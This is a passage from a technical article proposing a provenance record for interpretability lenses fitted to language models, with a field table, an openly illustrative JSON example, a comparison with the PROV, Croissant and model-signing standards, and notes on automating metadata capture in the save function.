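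| Processing | Each folding and centring switch | Mixing centred activations with a tool fitted on raw ones | Required |
| Norm | Whether the lens or the model applies the final norm | A missing or doubled norm | Required |
| Hook point | A description in words, the first layer's number, the target layer | Reading one layer too early or too late | Required |
| Basis and scaling | The coordinates, and any constant that multiplies the activations | Directions that point the wrong way, or features that switch on wrongly | Required |
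| Fitting data | Dataset and commit, number and length of texts, skipped positions, averaging rule | Refitting with a different recipe | Required |
| Known answer | Token IDs, an activation and the resulting readout | Combinations of errors that the other fields miss | Required |
| Licence | Terms for the tool and the model | Sharing a file without permission | Required |
| Library versions | Model library, readout library, PyTorch | Mistaking a software change for a real difference | Optional |
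| Seed | The random seed, if the fit uses one | Mistaking random variation for an error | Optional |
| Noise floor | Agreement between two half-sample fits, by layer | Expecting closer agreement than the sample allows | Optional |
| File hash | SHA-256 of the file of matrices | A damaged file, or diagnostics from a different fit | Optional |

The licence for a shared artifact can depend on the terms of the model it was computed from. solarkyle releases code under Apache 2.0 but provides the Gemma lenses under Google's Gemma terms, on the grounds that they derive from Gemma's weights. It's uncertain whether an average Jacobian legally counts as a derivative of the model, so it's sensible to list both licences.

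Here is a complete record for an imaginary Jacobian lens on the 1B Pythia model from earlier. The repository and commit are real, but the hashes, library versions and noise floor are made up.

```json
{
  "format": "readout-record/1",
  "model": {
    "repository": "EleutherAI/pythia-1b-deduped-v0",
    "revision": "021f79f50ff000ae1c159e22402ffec62284664d",
    "weights_hash": "sha256:4be07c...",
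    "config_hash": "sha256:91d72a...",
    "precision": "float32",
    "processing": {
      "fold_ln": false,
      "center_writing_weights": false,
      "center_unembed": false,
      "fold_value_biases": false,
      "refactor_factored_attn_matrices": false
    }
  },
  "input": {
    "tokenizer_revision": "021f79f50ff000ae1c159e22402ffec62284664d",
    "start_token": false,
    "chat_template": "none"
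  },
  "lens": {
    "type": "jacobian",
    "hook_point": "residual stream leaving the block",
    "first_block_number": 0,
    "source_blocks": [4, 8, 12],
    "target_block": 14,
    "final_norm": "model applies it after the lens",
    "basis": "as published",
    "input_scale": 1.0
  },
  "fit": {
    "dataset": "pile-validation-sample.jsonl",
    "dataset_hash": "sha256:c05e18...",
    "prompts": 1000,
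    "tokens_per_prompt": 128,
    "skipped_positions": {"first": 16, "last": 1},
    "averaging": "sum over targets, mean over sources, mean over prompts",
    "seed": "none",
    "library_versions": {"transformers": "5.22.0", "torch": "2.13.0"}
  },
  "checks": {
    "known_answer_file": "known_answer.safetensors",
    "known_answer_tolerance": 0.0001,
    "half_sample_cosine": {"4": 0.991, "8": 0.996, "12": 0.999}
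  },
  "file": {"name": "lens.safetensors", "hash": "sha256:7a3f90..."},
  "licence": {"lens": "Apache-2.0", "model": "Apache-2.0"}
}
```

The seed is "none" because this fit computes the Jacobians exactly. An explicit "none" or "unknown" avoids the ambiguity of an empty value. In the tuned-lens files, for example, an empty commit could mean that the publisher used the newest version or that nobody recorded the version.

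A file can't contain its own hash, so the record has to be a separate file. Separate files get lost, so it is worth also copying everything except the hash into the lens file.

### General standards

Existing standards could cover parts of this record. W3C PROV, a web standard from 2013, describes where something came from in terms of entities, activities and agents. The lens, the checkpoint and the text are entities, and a fitting activity generated the lens from the other two on behalf of a person, the agent. PROV is good for recording a chain of steps, such as those behind a lens merged from two halves, but it has no vocabulary for layers or normalisation. Two lenses with targets one layer apart could have identical PROV records unless the publishers added their own fields.

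Croissant is a format from the industry group MLCommons for describing machine-learning datasets. It covers a dataset's files, their hashes and the meaning of each column, so it could replace the dataset entries in the JSON example. It was not designed to describe processing after the data is loaded, such as truncating texts to 128 tokens and skipping the first 16 positions.

Model signing makes tampering detectable. The publisher signs a list of file hashes, and anyone who downloads the files can check that they match the list and that the signature is the publisher's. This is more secure than posting a hash on a web page, where an attacker could replace both the file and the hash. But signing doesn't test whether the contents are right, so if a publisher labels a layer-11 lens as layer 12 and signs it, the signature will still be valid.

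A publisher could use all three standards and still leave out the start token, the processing switches and the hook point. Adding them would be a small change, since PROV and Croissant both allow extra fields, but interpretability researchers would have to agree on their names.

### Will anyone fill it in?

People may not complete a record with 15 fields, and the tuned-lens collection supports this concern. The only configuration files with a commit are the 14 that the conversion script wrote in April 2023. The other 14 have the same field, but nobody filled it in. All six files for the later Llama 2 lenses have a hash, but none has a commit. The software could compute the hash from the model, whereas the user probably had to supply the commit.

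Provenance recorded outside a shared artifact doesn't reach people who download only the artifact. Tuned Lens' *Training and evaluating lenses* asks contributors to give the dataset, the training command and preferably a link to the training log when they submit a lens. Contributors put this information in the description of the upload request, so someone who downloads the lens gets the matrices and the configuration file without it.

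Automatic capture works better, but it only covers what its designers thought of. For example, the *pythia-160m-deduped* training log in levmckinney (2023) records the exact commit of the training code, the full command, the Python version and the GPU type. But the command identifies the model only by name and the training text only as "val.jsonl", a file on the machine that ran it. The run was on 28 April 2023, after EleutherAI had replaced the weights behind that name, so it probably used the new ones. The file is probably the Pile's validation set, because the Tuned Lens guide tells users to download a file of that name. Both guesses seem safe, but recording the model's commit and the file's hash would have made them unnecessary.

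Automation can also repeat one mistake across a whole collection. The conversion script recorded the commit from the day of conversion for all 14 lenses, and levmckinney later deleted 22 hashes at once. A person filling in forms might have made fewer identical errors but would probably have left more fields empty.

The best place to capture the record is the function that saves the lens, because the model, the tokenizer and the fitting settings are all in memory at that point. The commit takes one line if the script downloaded the model with `snapshot_download`, which normally names the folder after it:

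```python
from pathlib import Path
revision = Path(path).name
```

The save function can fill in most of the other fields, including the hashes, the precision, the library versions and the number of prompts. It can also run a short prompt through the lens it is about to save and store the output as the known answer, which would have avoided the pilot mix-up. The publisher would then type only what software can't detect, mainly the licence and the origin of any local dataset.

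*Jacobian Lens Playground* already does some of this. Its fitting script writes the metadata that the demo needs and uploads the lens in the same step. Publishers have a reason to use the script because the demo can then list their lens. A record is more likely to be complete when a loader or website depends on it.
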